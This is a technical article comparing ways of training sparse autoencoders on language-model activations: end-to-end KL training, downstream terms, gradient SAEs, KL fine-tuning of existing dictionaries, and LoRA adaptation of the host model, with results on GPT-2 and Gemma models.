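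The KL gradient vanishes once the spliced model reproduces the original output, but the cross-entropy gradient usually remains even if the reconstruction is perfect. For example, if the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, cross-entropy training pushes the SAE to raise that probability, and a latent that raised it would describe a computation the original model doesn't perform.

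KL divergence also provides more information from each training token, because it compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2), while cross-entropy on the text uses only the probability of the correct token.

### The right output by a different route

The pure end-to-end loss does not directly constrain what happens between the SAE and the output. Suppose that in the original model, a direction at layer 6 represents France, and layer 8 reads it and writes a direction that makes "Paris" the likely next token. A pure end-to-end SAE at layer 6 could have a latent that reads the France direction and writes the Paris direction itself. The residual stream would carry the Paris direction to the output, and the KL divergence would be low. But a researcher studying the SAE would wrongly conclude that the original model had already computed the answer at layer 6.

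The downstream terms penalize this shortcut, because at layer 7 the original stream contains no Paris direction yet. Since each layer adds its output to the same stream, the error at a later layer is

$$\hat{x}^{k} - x^{k} = \left(\hat{x}^{\ell} - x^{\ell}\right) + \text{changes in what the layers in between add}.$$

An error at the SAE persists at every later layer unless something cancels it, so the downstream loss terms also indirectly encourage good reconstruction at the SAE's own layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the SAE may keep features that matter less to the output.

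Among three layer-6 SAEs that added similar amounts of loss, the pure end-to-end SAE had much higher squared error than the local one at every later layer. The end-to-end SAE trained with the downstream terms had almost the same error as the local SAE at later layers, and differed from it mainly at layer 6. SAEs at layers 2 and 10 showed the same pattern.

Some of the pure SAE's error is only a matter of length. GPT-2 normalizes the stream before each layer reads it, so a reconstruction that is much too short still has nearly the same effect on the next layer. The L1 penalty meanwhile rewards small latents. Leaving out the first token of each text, these were the average lengths of the reconstructions relative to the original activations:

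| Training | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 98% | 92% | 91% |
| Pure end-to-end | 67% | 31% | 15% |
| End-to-end with downstream terms | 74% | 56% | 32% |

This shrinkage isn't quite harmless, because later layers add their outputs to a residual stream with a much smaller norm, so those outputs carry more weight relative to what was already there. When Braun and colleagues normalized the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs looked much better, but the overall pattern was similar. The pure end-to-end version does seem to lead to different activations in later layers.

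### Fewer active latents for the same loss

The main experiments used about 410 million tokens of web text per SAE, with separate SAEs before layers 2, 6 and 10 and a range of sparsity coefficients. Braun and colleagues count a latent as alive if it activates at least once in 500,000 tokens. These are the SAEs they selected for having a similar rise in loss:

| Layer | Training | L0 | Alive latents | Rise in cross-entropy |
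|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Pure end-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | With downstream terms | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | Pure end-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | With downstream terms | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | Pure end-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | With downstream terms | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

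Braun and colleagues claim that end-to-end SAEs need fewer than half as many active latents for the same performance, and the table mostly supports this. At layer 6, the SAE with downstream terms uses 53% as many latents as the local SAE, but it also adds less loss. At layer 10, both end-to-end SAEs use well under half as many, but they add slightly more loss than the local SAE, so the comparison overstates their advantage a little.

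One can also fix L0 and compare the loss. At layer 6, interpolating between SAEs with L0 from 50 to 300, Braun and colleagues found that both kinds of end-to-end SAE added less than 45% as much loss as local ones. Individual pairs with similar L0 show that the advantage depends on the layer:

| Layer | L0 | Rise, local | Rise, pure end-to-end | Rise, with downstream terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 to 19 | 0.101 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
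| 6 | 37 to 43 | 0.228 | 0.099 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 62 to 75 | 0.202 | 0.131 | 0.144 |

At layer 10, the end-to-end SAEs add about two thirds as much loss as the local SAE, with a slightly lower L0.

The claim about the total number of latents is weaker. At equal loss, the end-to-end SAEs have fewer alive latents in every case, but much of this comes from their lower L0. In the pairs with similar L0, the pure end-to-end SAE has slightly more alive latents than the local one at layers 2 and 6. Only the version with downstream terms has fewer at all three layers. Raising the learning rate also leaves fewer latents alive for every kind of SAE, and up to a point this barely reduces performance.

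Extra compute doesn't explain the gap in loss. Braun and colleagues gave local SAEs two thirds more latents or twice as much text, and neither noticeably improved the trade-off between L0 and loss. They found the same advantage for end-to-end training in TinyStories-1M, a million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Both models are small, though, and the experiments insert only one SAE at a time, always in the residual stream.

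### What the latents represent

Local SAEs may use some of their latents to represent things the model doesn't use. To look for such latents, Braun and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps that put similar directions close together, and searched for regions where one kind of SAE had many more latents than another. At layer 10 they found a region with 593 latents from the local SAE and only two from the SAE with downstream terms. The 593 latents had no obvious theme, but they all pointed partly away from the direction of largest variance in the activations.

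This direction is almost exactly that of the massive activation at the first token of a text. The SAE with downstream terms reproduces it almost perfectly at that token (a correlation of 0.996 between input and output) but poorly at other tokens (0.26). To test whether this mattered, Braun and colleagues replaced the activation's component along this direction with the component from an unrelated text, leaving first tokens unchanged. The resulting KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest among the 30 directions with the most variance. So the local SAE had used about 2% of its alive latents to represent a quantity that barely affects the output.

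The maps also suggest less feature splitting in the SAE with downstream terms. At layer 6, the local SAE had separate latents for "by" in "led by", "stop by", "issued by" and so on, while the SAE with downstream terms had latents for "by" or "from" in a wide range of contexts. But in another region, which mostly covers the marker between documents, the SAE with downstream terms had 48 latents and the local SAE had two. These comparisons come from inspecting a few regions by eye, so they can't show how common each pattern is.

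A cruder measure, which covers the whole dictionary, is the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbor in the same SAE, averaged over all latents. At layer 6, this average was 0.04 higher for the local SAE than for the SAE trained with downstream terms, and 0.166 higher than for the pure end-to-end SAE. Local latents are more tightly clustered, as one would expect if more of them are fragments of the same feature.

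Latents from the SAE trained with downstream terms resembled those from the local SAE much more than the pure end-to-end latents did. Many had a close counterpart in the local SAE, but a second group had nothing similar there.

### Whether another seed finds the same latents

Braun and colleagues retrained their SAEs from a different random seed. The local SAEs and those with downstream terms each learned latents similar to the ones they had learned before. The pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones, even though their loss and L0 hardly changed. A possible explanation, based on the matrix $F$, is that if the output is insensitive to many directions, a latent's decoder can point partly along any of them without affecting the loss.

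The latents of pure end-to-end SAEs differ between seeds in when they activate as well as in the directions they write. A reader of Apollo Research's online summary of the paper measured the overlap between the tokens on which matching latents activate, and it was also much lower for the pure end-to-end SAEs. If the latents had still activated on the same text, the difference in directions might have been less serious.

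Local training isn't a reliable standard for judging the other losses. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that standard SAEs often learn different dictionaries when only the seed changes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) used 21 TopK SAEs for each layer of GPT-2 and found that latents that recur across seeds were more common at deeper layers. Braun and colleagues' result is best read as a ranking of three losses on one model. It doesn't establish that latents from local training, or from training with downstream terms, are the model's real units.

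### Effect on the output and interpretability

Latents trained on the output can affect it less than locally trained ones, though one would expect them to affect it strongly. Lee and Heimersheim tested this at layer 6 of GPT-2 small by picking latents that were inactive on a text, adding their directions to the activations and measuring how much the next-token distribution changed. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, latents from the pure end-to-end SAE had the smallest effect. Latents from the SAE trained with downstream terms had less effect than local ones when the added vector was short, and the difference narrowed as the vector got longer.

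Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the pure end-to-end latents spread more evenly over all directions, including many that the model is insensitive to. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs then explain more of the model's performance. The test also adds each latent to text where it doesn't normally activate, so a latent that matters a lot in its usual context could have little effect in the test.

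The errors behaved more as expected. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations towards and beyond their end-to-end reconstructions, the output changed little until the displacement reached a length of about 50, and then changed steeply. (Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average.) The errors of end-to-end SAEs seem to lie in directions that have little effect on the model's output, but only up to a certain length.

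To measure interpretability, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo describe about 200 latents from each SAE and GPT-3.5 Turbo predict activations from the descriptions. They compared local SAEs with SAEs trained with downstream terms. At similar L0, the scores did not differ significantly at any of the three layers. At similar loss, the SAEs with downstream terms scored 0.08 higher at layer 2 and 0.10 higher at layer 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. These SAEs seem to score higher because they need fewer active latents to reach that loss, as the advantage disappears at similar L0. Both the descriptions and the tests relied on the texts that activate a latent most strongly, so a description could score well and still be far too broad.

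In *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), three raters found latents from end-to-end SAEs slightly less interpretable than those from ordinary TopK SAEs. They rated 384 latents from SAEs in four layers of GPT-2 small, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. The evidence on GPT-2 small therefore suggests that SAEs trained with the downstream version are about as interpretable as locally trained ones, and that those trained with the pure version may be slightly less so.

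### Training time

End-to-end training is slower because every batch has to go all the way through the model and back. Braun and colleagues timed each method on one A100 GPU. In hours, their results were:

| Training | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Pure end-to-end | 12.4 | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| End-to-end with downstream terms | 12.5 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The ratio falls from about 3.3 at layer 2 to 1.9 at layer 10, because there are fewer layers to backpropagate through when the SAE is later in the model. Braun and colleagues give an overall ratio of 2.5 in their conference slides. The downstream terms add almost no computation, since the training step already computes those activations.

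The gap can be much wider when a project trains several SAEs. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Adam Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training spends four times as much compute on running the model as local training does, because it needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Local training can also stop the forward pass at the SAE's layer, which saves another factor of two at a middle layer, and reuse the same activations for several SAEs. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training spends up to 48 times as much compute on running the model ($4 \times 2 \times 6$). The effect on total training time depends on how large the SAEs are compared with the model.

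End-to-end training also rules out shuffling activations across texts, because each batch has to keep whole sequences together for the later attention blocks. Local training can mix activations from thousands of texts into each batch, which improves the resulting SAEs.

### Tests on a larger model

Karvonen repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B, which is many times larger than GPT-2 small, training SAEs with about 65,000 latents on 500 million tokens. He used TopK, which avoids the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also used TopK in its version of end-to-end SAEs. Karvonen's end-to-end loss combined KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's layer, so it doesn't exactly match any of Braun and colleagues' three losses.

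The benefit depended on sparsity. With 160 active latents, ordinary local training was as good as end-to-end training or slightly better. Karvonen suggests that squared error may be a sufficient target when a dictionary can use that many latents, which is consistent with the choice of loss mattering most when latents are scarce. He trained all methods on the same unshuffled data for a fair comparison, but local SAEs usually have the advantage of shuffled data, so the results may overstate the benefit of end-to-end training in practice.

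Karvonen suspects that the unshuffled data explain his end-to-end SAEs' lower scores on RAVEL and other SAEBench tests. When he fine-tuned existing SAEs on the model's output, going from 2 to 32 sequences per batch made no significant difference to their scores, which is weak evidence against that explanation. He also suggests that end-to-end latents may be closer to what the model computes, and that this computation may be too messy to score well on the tests. His results don't settle the question. To lower the loss, he recommends local training followed by a short period of training on the output, which gets most of the benefit of end-to-end training with much less compute.

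Braun and colleagues anticipated the worry that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. They argue that a good explanation of a network should account for its performance, so performance is the right thing to optimize. This is a reasonable target, but optimizing for it means that a low KL divergence is no longer independent evidence that the latents are good. The mixed SAEBench results give this concern some empirical support.

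### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues tried to take the effect on the output into account without training on it. They started from the observation that the length of a small change to GPT-2's activations correlates only weakly with the resulting change in loss. The effects of two changes of the same length could differ by a factor of up to a thousand, depending on their directions. The gradient of the loss predicted the effect better than length did, especially for small changes and at later layers.

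A gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that uses this gradient to choose its active latents. Let $p_i$ be latent $i$'s value before selection, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $\mathcal{L}(x)$ the model's cross-entropy loss as a function of the activation. The SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the largest values of

$$p_i \left(1 + \beta \,\lvert d_i^{T}\, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x) \rvert \right)$$

and sets the rest to zero. This $\beta$ is a separate constant, which Olmo and colleagues set to $10^5$. The product $p_i \lvert d_i^{T} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x) \rvert$ estimates how much the loss would change if latent $i$ were switched off.

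Suppose the SAE can keep only one latent, and the two candidates have $p_1 = 3$ and $p_2 = 2$. An ordinary TopK SAE keeps the first. If the gradient terms are $0.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the scores become $3 \times 1.5 = 4.5$ and $2 \times 4 = 8$, so a gradient SAE keeps the second. That latent still contributes its original value of 2 to the reconstruction, because the gradient affects only which latent is kept.

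The training loss remains squared error. But latents that aren't selected for a token get no update from it, so over time the SAE has to learn to reconstruct activations from latents that influence the model's output. Olmo and colleagues also considered putting the gradients in the loss, but found that this tended to be unstable and take a lot of compute.

They ran their main experiments at layer 7 of GPT-2 small with about 14 million tokens, far less than Braun and colleagues used. The gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and added slightly less loss at the same L0, mainly when L0 was high. They also added less loss in larger versions of GPT-2. With 32 active latents, the three methods compared as follows:

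| | TopK | Gradient SAE | End-to-end TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | 43% | 34% | 29% |
| Share of tokens on which the median latent activates | 0.43% | 0.24% | 1.10% |
| Interpretability, as rated by people | Similar to gradient SAEs | Similar to TopK | Slightly lower |

The biggest gain was in steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the tokens its direction most favored and measured how much their probability rose. The average rise was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, with less effect on other tokens. The strongest latents were about equally strong in both, and the averages differed because gradient SAEs had fewer latents that did nothing.

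On GPT-2, a gradient SAE took about as long to train as a TopK SAE. But even after training, each use of it needs a forward pass to the output and a backward pass to the SAE, so it is less convenient to use than an end-to-end SAE. The gradient also depends on the token that actually came next, so the choice of latents uses information the model didn't have when it made its prediction. Some of the improvement in loss could come from that information. The absolute value in the formula limits this problem, because it hides whether a latent makes the correct token more or less likely.

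Olmo and colleagues raise a different concern, that if activations sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output, the gradient at the activation may poorly predict the effect of the larger changes that matter.

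## Fine-tuning an already trained dictionary on the model's output

End-to-end training needs compute-intensive passes through the host model on every training token. To limit these, Karvonen's *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* trains the SAE locally on shuffled activations as usual, then adds KL divergence to the loss for only the last 25 million tokens. The host model stays frozen throughout.

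### Balancing two losses on different scales

Write $E$ for the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ and $D$ for the KL divergence between the spliced model's output and the original's, both averaged over a batch. The loss in the final stage is

$$L_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E + \alpha D\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{E}{D + 10^{-8}}.$$

Karvonen recomputes the KL term's weight, $\alpha$, for every batch because the ratio of squared error to KL divergence varied from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether he normalized the activations. Suppose a batch has a squared error of 100 and a KL divergence of 0.2. Without scaling, the KL term would be about 0.2% of their sum. With $\alpha = 500$, the KL term is also 100, and averaging the two terms gives a loss of 100, as in local training.

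The gradient shows what this balance does. With $\alpha$ held constant,

$$\nabla L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\nabla E + \frac{E}{D}\nabla D\right) = \frac{E}{2}\left(\nabla \ln E + \nabla \ln D\right),$$

so a 1% cut in KL divergence is worth as much as a 1% cut in squared error, whatever their units.

The code must treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise $\alpha D$ simplifies to $E$, the KL divergence cancels out, and the SAE gets only ordinary local training. The total loss equals $E$ in either case, so a plot of it can't show whether the KL divergence is falling.

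Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. The validation loss was virtually the same as with the squared-error term included, but the squared error was much worse. Keeping the term therefore barely worsens predictions, and it guards against the problem that Braun and colleagues described, in which an SAE produces the right output through different computations from the original model's.

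### Carrying over the sparsity penalty

TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty, but Karvonen's ReLU SAEs have one:

$$\lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert w_i \rVert_1,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes. Weighting by the size of $w_i$ stops the SAE from escaping the penalty by making its latents smaller and their directions longer. Since the reconstruction loss keeps its old scale, the $\lambda$ from local training should still give about the same L0. The same goes for auxiliary losses, such as those that prevent dead latents.

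In practice L0 drifted a little, possibly because the activations were no longer shuffled. Karvonen added a controller that lowers $\lambda$ by 0.1% at each step if L0 is below its target and raises it by 0.1% otherwise. The controller can double $\lambda$ in about 700 steps, and his fine-tuning runs on ReLU SAEs lasted about 7,300 steps (15 million tokens in batches of 2,048), so it had plenty of time to correct a drift.

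Learning rate decay was also important. Karvonen decreased the rate linearly from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to zero, although his appendix lists a constant rate for the comparison with full end-to-end training.

### How much of the gap it closes

Fine-tuning reduced the rise in cross-entropy from splicing by 20% to 50%. For example, a dictionary that added 0.20 to the loss before fine-tuning would add between 0.10 and 0.16 afterwards.

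Karvonen compared fine-tuning with full end-to-end training on the same 500 million tokens, using TopK SAEs with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active latents on Gemma-2-2B. He also trained a Pythia-160M SAE with about 16,000 latents, 80 of them active. At 40 or more active latents, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or slightly beat the end-to-end SAEs. At 20, they did worse and hadn't finished converging, so very sparse dictionaries may need a longer final stage or a different learning rate. The choice of loss also seems to matter most for very sparse dictionaries.

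### The saving in compute

Take one forward pass of the host model over a million tokens as the unit of compute. Using Karvonen's estimate that end-to-end training costs four units per million tokens, his 500-million-token budget works out as follows:

| Set-up | Full end-to-end | Local, then fine-tuning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE, always running the whole model | 500 × 4 = 2,000 | 475 + 25 × 4 = 575 | 71% |
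| One SAE at a middle layer, stopping there during local training | 2,000 | 237.5 + 100 = 337.5 | 83% |
| Six such SAEs sharing their activations | 12,000 | 237.5 + 600 = 837.5 | 93% |

These figures leave out the compute used to train the SAE, which is the same for both methods. Karvonen found that total time fell by about 50% in the first set-up. If time is proportional to compute, training the SAE took as long as about 1.7 forward passes over the same tokens. The factor of four is probably too high for a middle layer, because the second forward pass and the backward pass only have to cover the layers above the SAE.

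Someone who already has a locally trained SAE only needs to run the final stage, which takes 100 units. This makes it practical to improve dictionaries that other people have published.

### Do all locally trained SAEs share one simple error?

Karvonen compared fine-tuning with several other ways of reducing KL divergence. Some used LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. Most of the comparisons used one TopK SAE with 80 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

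| What he trained after local training | Reduction in added loss |
|---|---|
| The whole SAE | Largest |
| LoRA adapters in every layer of the host model | Slightly smaller |
| LoRA adapters only in the host's layers after the SAE | Much smaller |
| A low-rank linear adapter on the SAE's output | About 60% of the largest |
| A small MLP on the SAE's output | About 60% of the largest |
| A rank-2 LoRA adapter on the SAE's own weights | More than half of the largest |

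Karvonen found that training the linear adapter or the small MLP on top of the fine-tuned SAE barely reduced the loss further. He infers that local training leaves a common source of error that is easy to correct. This would explain why such different methods all work and why 25 million tokens are enough.

The failure of the linear adapter to add anything is weak evidence for this. The adapter changes the reconstruction to $\hat{x} + UV\hat{x}$, where $U$ and $V$ are small matrices. Since $\hat{x} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$, the result is

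$$(I + UV)\hat{x} = \left[(I + UV)W_{dec}\right]z + (I + UV)b_{dec},$$

which is the output of an SAE with a different decoder. Fine-tuning the decoder can therefore already make any change that the adapter can. Once it has converged, the adapter has almost nothing left to do, even if the original SAE had a hundred unrelated faults.

The MLP is nonlinear, so this algebra doesn't cover it, but it receives only the reconstruction and can't recover information the latents left out. Suppose an SAE adds 0.20 to the loss, of which 0.12 comes from missing information, and fine-tuning removes the other 0.08. The MLP alone would remove 0.05, but adding it after fine-tuning wouldn't reduce the loss further, whether the 0.08 came from one error or many. LoRA adapters placed before the SAE are different because they can change what the SAE receives. Stacking those on a fine-tuned SAE would be a stronger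 test, but Karvonen gives detailed stacking results only for the adapters on the SAE's output.

The rank-2 result is better evidence that a large part of the removable loss has a simple correction, at least in this SAE. A rank-2 adapter can make only a very restricted change to a weight matrix, yet it achieved more than half of the gain.

It's less clear what the error is. Uniform shrinkage is a poor candidate, because lengthening every reconstruction by 10% means adding $0.1I$, which has full rank. An error along one or two dominant directions would fit better, and Delisle and Tan found a single direction with most of the variance in several models. The linearly predictable error that Engels and colleagues found doesn't identify the error here, because their regression used the original activation, which an adapter on the SAE's output can't access. A more direct test for a common source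 would be to check whether the methods improve predictions on the same tokens and move the activations in the same directions.

None of this affects the practical advice. Fine-tuning the SAE gives the largest gain, adds no parts and leaves the host model alone.

### Effects on SAEBench scores

Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEs from the SAEBench suite on Gemma-2-2B for 15 million tokens. The direction of the change often depended on the type of SAE:

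| Task | ReLU SAEs | TopK SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Large improvement | Small, inconsistent changes |
| RAVEL | Large improvement | Worse |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Worse | Better |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Worse | Better |
| Unlearning | No clear trend reported | Worse |

Counting the improvements against the declines would be a mistake, because SCR and TPP are the two tasks that Chanin rejected. Zeroing fewer latents doesn't make SCR reliable. Even with 10 zeroed, the SCR score fell during training for two of the four SAEs he followed.

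Karvonen's results for these tasks are inconsistent. Fine-tuning improved SCR and TPP for the TopK SAEs from SAEBench, but slightly lowered both scores for the SAEs he trained from scratch. He also varied the number of zeroed latents and kept the best score for each SAE, which made the TopK improvements look larger. Taking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result for every SAE, so these larger improvements are weak evidence that fine-tuning helps.

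With SCR and TPP set aside, fine-tuning improves ReLU SAEs on both sparse probing and RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs have more room to improve because they reconstruct activations less well and suffer from shrinkage. For TopK SAEs, fine-tuning lowers the loss but also lowers performance on RAVEL. The reliability of this drop depends on which RAVEL score fell. In Chanin's audit, the overall score was very stable between runs, but differences in its "cause" component, which measures whether edits change the intended attribute, had to be at least 0.075 to be reliable.

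If interpretable latents matter more than low loss, fine-tuning therefore makes sense for a ReLU SAE but probably not for a TopK SAE. The case for fine-tuning is stronger when tracing circuits, because a smaller reconstruction error leaves less of the computation in error nodes. Karvonen expects fine-tuning to help there but didn't test it.

Fine-tuning may also make existing descriptions of latents inaccurate. In three of the four kinds of SAE that Karvonen checked, the decoder changed more than the encoder. The exception was the ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents. This suggests that fine-tuning usually changes what a latent adds to the reconstruction more than when it activates. A description based on the texts that activate a latent may well still apply, but claims about the latent's effect on the output need checking again.

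### Dictionaries that have used it

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, applied the method to skip transcoders, which have an affine path around the latents. Their host was SmolLM2-135M, and each transcoder had 32 active latents. They compared ordinary latents with binary ones, whose activation can only be 0 or 1. They found that fine-tuning can improve the spliced model's performance, but it barely affected sparse probing scores, averaged here over three seeds:

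| Layer | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Binary, before | Binary, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 66.4 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 76.4 | 77.3 |

None of these changes is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. Quirke and colleagues' table shows binary transcoders ahead of ordinary ones at three of the four layers before fine-tuning, although they write that the binary ones did better only afterward.

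The largest release to use the method is Gemma Scope 2, a public set of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) released it in December. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, say they fine-tuned "a select few" of the dictionaries. They added a weight $\beta$ to the loss:

$$L_{\text{finetune}} = \frac{E + \alpha\beta D}{1 + \beta}.$$

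Setting $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's version and $\beta = 0$ gives local training. The total equals $E$ for any $\beta$, so adjusting $\beta$ doesn't change the balance with the sparsity penalty. $\alpha$ is held constant when computing the gradient.

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, used KL fine-tuning for a different purpose. They trained a TopK SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing for each token the layer that seemed to matter most to the prediction. Splicing in this SAE lowered the model's cross-entropy by 0.20, so the spliced model predicted text better than the original. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder, adding KL divergence to the squared error. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 on their scale, close to the 109 of an ordinary TopK SAE, but cross-entropy rose to 0.07 above the original model's.

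The fine-tuning is an improvement for someone who wants to explain the original model, even though it raised the cross-entropy loss and would be judged a failure by that measure. The result also shows that adjusting the decoder alone can remove most of the divergence in some SAEs.

### Signs that fine-tuning is going wrong

It is most important to log squared error and KL divergence separately on held-out text, because the KL term can't be read from the total loss. If the KL divergence doesn't fall at all, the most likely bug is a gradient passing through $\alpha$. If it is still falling steeply when the learning rate reaches zero, the run was too short.

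A small rise in squared error is acceptable if KL divergence falls. A steep rise suggests that the SAE's reconstructions lead to the right output through a different computation in the model. The automatic balancing can make this worse, because $\alpha$ grows with the squared error and puts more weight on KL divergence. A fixed $\alpha$ or a smaller $\beta$ should help.

L0 can drift during fine-tuning because a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE can lower its loss by using more latents. If L0 rises from 60 to 80, the fair comparison is with a local SAE at 80. To limit the drift, one can use Karvonen's controller or the penalty from McDougall and colleagues, which grows with the squared distance between L0 and a target. TopK SAEs can't drift this way, but if a BatchTopK SAE uses fixed thresholds at inference, they should be recalculated after fine-tuning.

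Karvonen's batches held only one or two sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a latent for a rare topic can go many steps without an update while the weights around it change, and it may stop activating. Counting the latents that activate on the same large sample of text before and after fine-tuning would show how many have been lost. If many have, a lower learning rate or larger batches are worth trying.

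## Fine-tuning the host model to work with the dictionary

Karvonen's method adjusts the dictionary, whereas Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, freeze a trained SAE and fine-tune the host model to work with its reconstructions. This also reduces the loss from splicing, but the latents are then part of a slightly different model from the one researchers set out to study.

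### Low-rank adapters

Retraining all of the host's weights would be expensive and could change the model a great deal. Chen and colleagues instead use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each chosen matrix. In the notation of *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), a weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{out} \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{in}},$$

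where $r$ is the rank of the adapter and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. One of the two small matrices usually starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

The adapter has few weights because $A$ and $B$ each have one small dimension, the rank. One MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B maps 2,304 dimensions to 9,216 neurons, so it has about 21.2 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has $16 \times (2{,}304 + 9{,}216) = 184{,}320$ weights, or 0.9% as many. A rank-64 adapter has 3.5% as many.

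*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* also argues that an adapter's effect on the residual stream can have a much higher effective rank than $r$. For one matrix, $BAx$ always lies in the space spanned by the $r$ columns of $B$, but adapters in many matrices, with nonlinear functions between them, can together move the stream in many more directions. So a low rank limits the change to each matrix more than it limits the change to the model.

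### Training the host around a frozen SAE

Each training step runs the original host without the SAE, which gives the next-token distribution $p$. It then runs the adapted host with the SAE spliced in, which gives $q_{A,B}$. Training minimizes the KL divergence between them,

$$\min_{A,B}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_{A,B})\right],$$

and updates only the adapters. As in end-to-end training, the target is the original model's output.

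A simple case shows how an adapter can help. Suppose the SAE reconstructs an activation perfectly, except that it returns the component along a unit direction $d$ at 80% of its proper length. The next matrix, $W$, then receives $(I - 0.2\,dd^{T})x$ instead of $x$. Changing the matrix to

$$W' = W + 0.25\,(Wd)\,d^{T}$$

restores exactly the result that $W$ would have given on the original activation. The change has rank 1, with $B = 0.25\,Wd$ and $A = d^{T}$. Stretching the decoder along $d$ would fix the same fault, which is one reason why the gains from adapters and from fine-tuning the SAE overlap.

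An adapter placed after the SAE can't bring back information that the SAE has removed. Later layers see only the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, so the best they can do is to predict the average of the original model's outputs over all the activations that share this reconstruction:

$$q^{*}(\hat{x}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p(x) \mid \hat{x}\,\right].$$

In the two-direction example, $v$ is independent of $u$, so the added loss stays at $\ln 2$ however long one trains the later layers.

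### Results on Gemma Scope

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Gemma Scope while varying the sparsity and width of the SAE, the size of the host model, the rank of the adapters and the layer. Across these settings, the method closed 30% to 55% of the gap in cross-entropy. For example, an SAE that added 0.20 to the loss would add 0.09 to 0.14 after the host was fine-tuned.

The percentages can mislead someone choosing between SAEs, because a smaller percentage can be a larger reduction in loss. If a very sparse SAE adds 0.40 to the loss, closing 30% of that gap removes 0.12. If another SAE adds 0.10, closing 55% of the gap removes only 0.055. The very sparse SAE still adds far more loss after fine-tuning, 0.28 compared with 0.045.

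Much of the benefit comes from adapting the first layer that receives the reconstruction. When Chen and colleagues adapted only that layer, they got 88% of the loss reduction achieved with the full set of adapters. That layer can correct what it reads and write a correction into the residual stream for the layers above. The result suggests that most of the error an adapter can fix is simple enough for one layer to undo.

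### Speed compared with end-to-end training

The method reached the same cross-entropy as an end-to-end SAE 3 to 20 times faster on Gemma-2-2B and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama-3.2-1B. It was faster because it does most of its training locally, which takes little compute, before any gradients have to pass through the host model.

That comparison is with end-to-end training from scratch, though, and Karvonen's short fine-tuning stage has since removed most of that disadvantage. Karvonen found that this stage took slightly less time than training rank-16 adapters on the same number of tokens, so speed is no longer a good reason to adapt the host instead of the SAE.

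### Where to put the adapters

Adapters can go in every layer of the host or only in the layers after the SAE. Karvonen got much weaker results when they were only after the SAE. This makes sense, because adapters before the SAE can change its input and move useful information into directions that it preserves.

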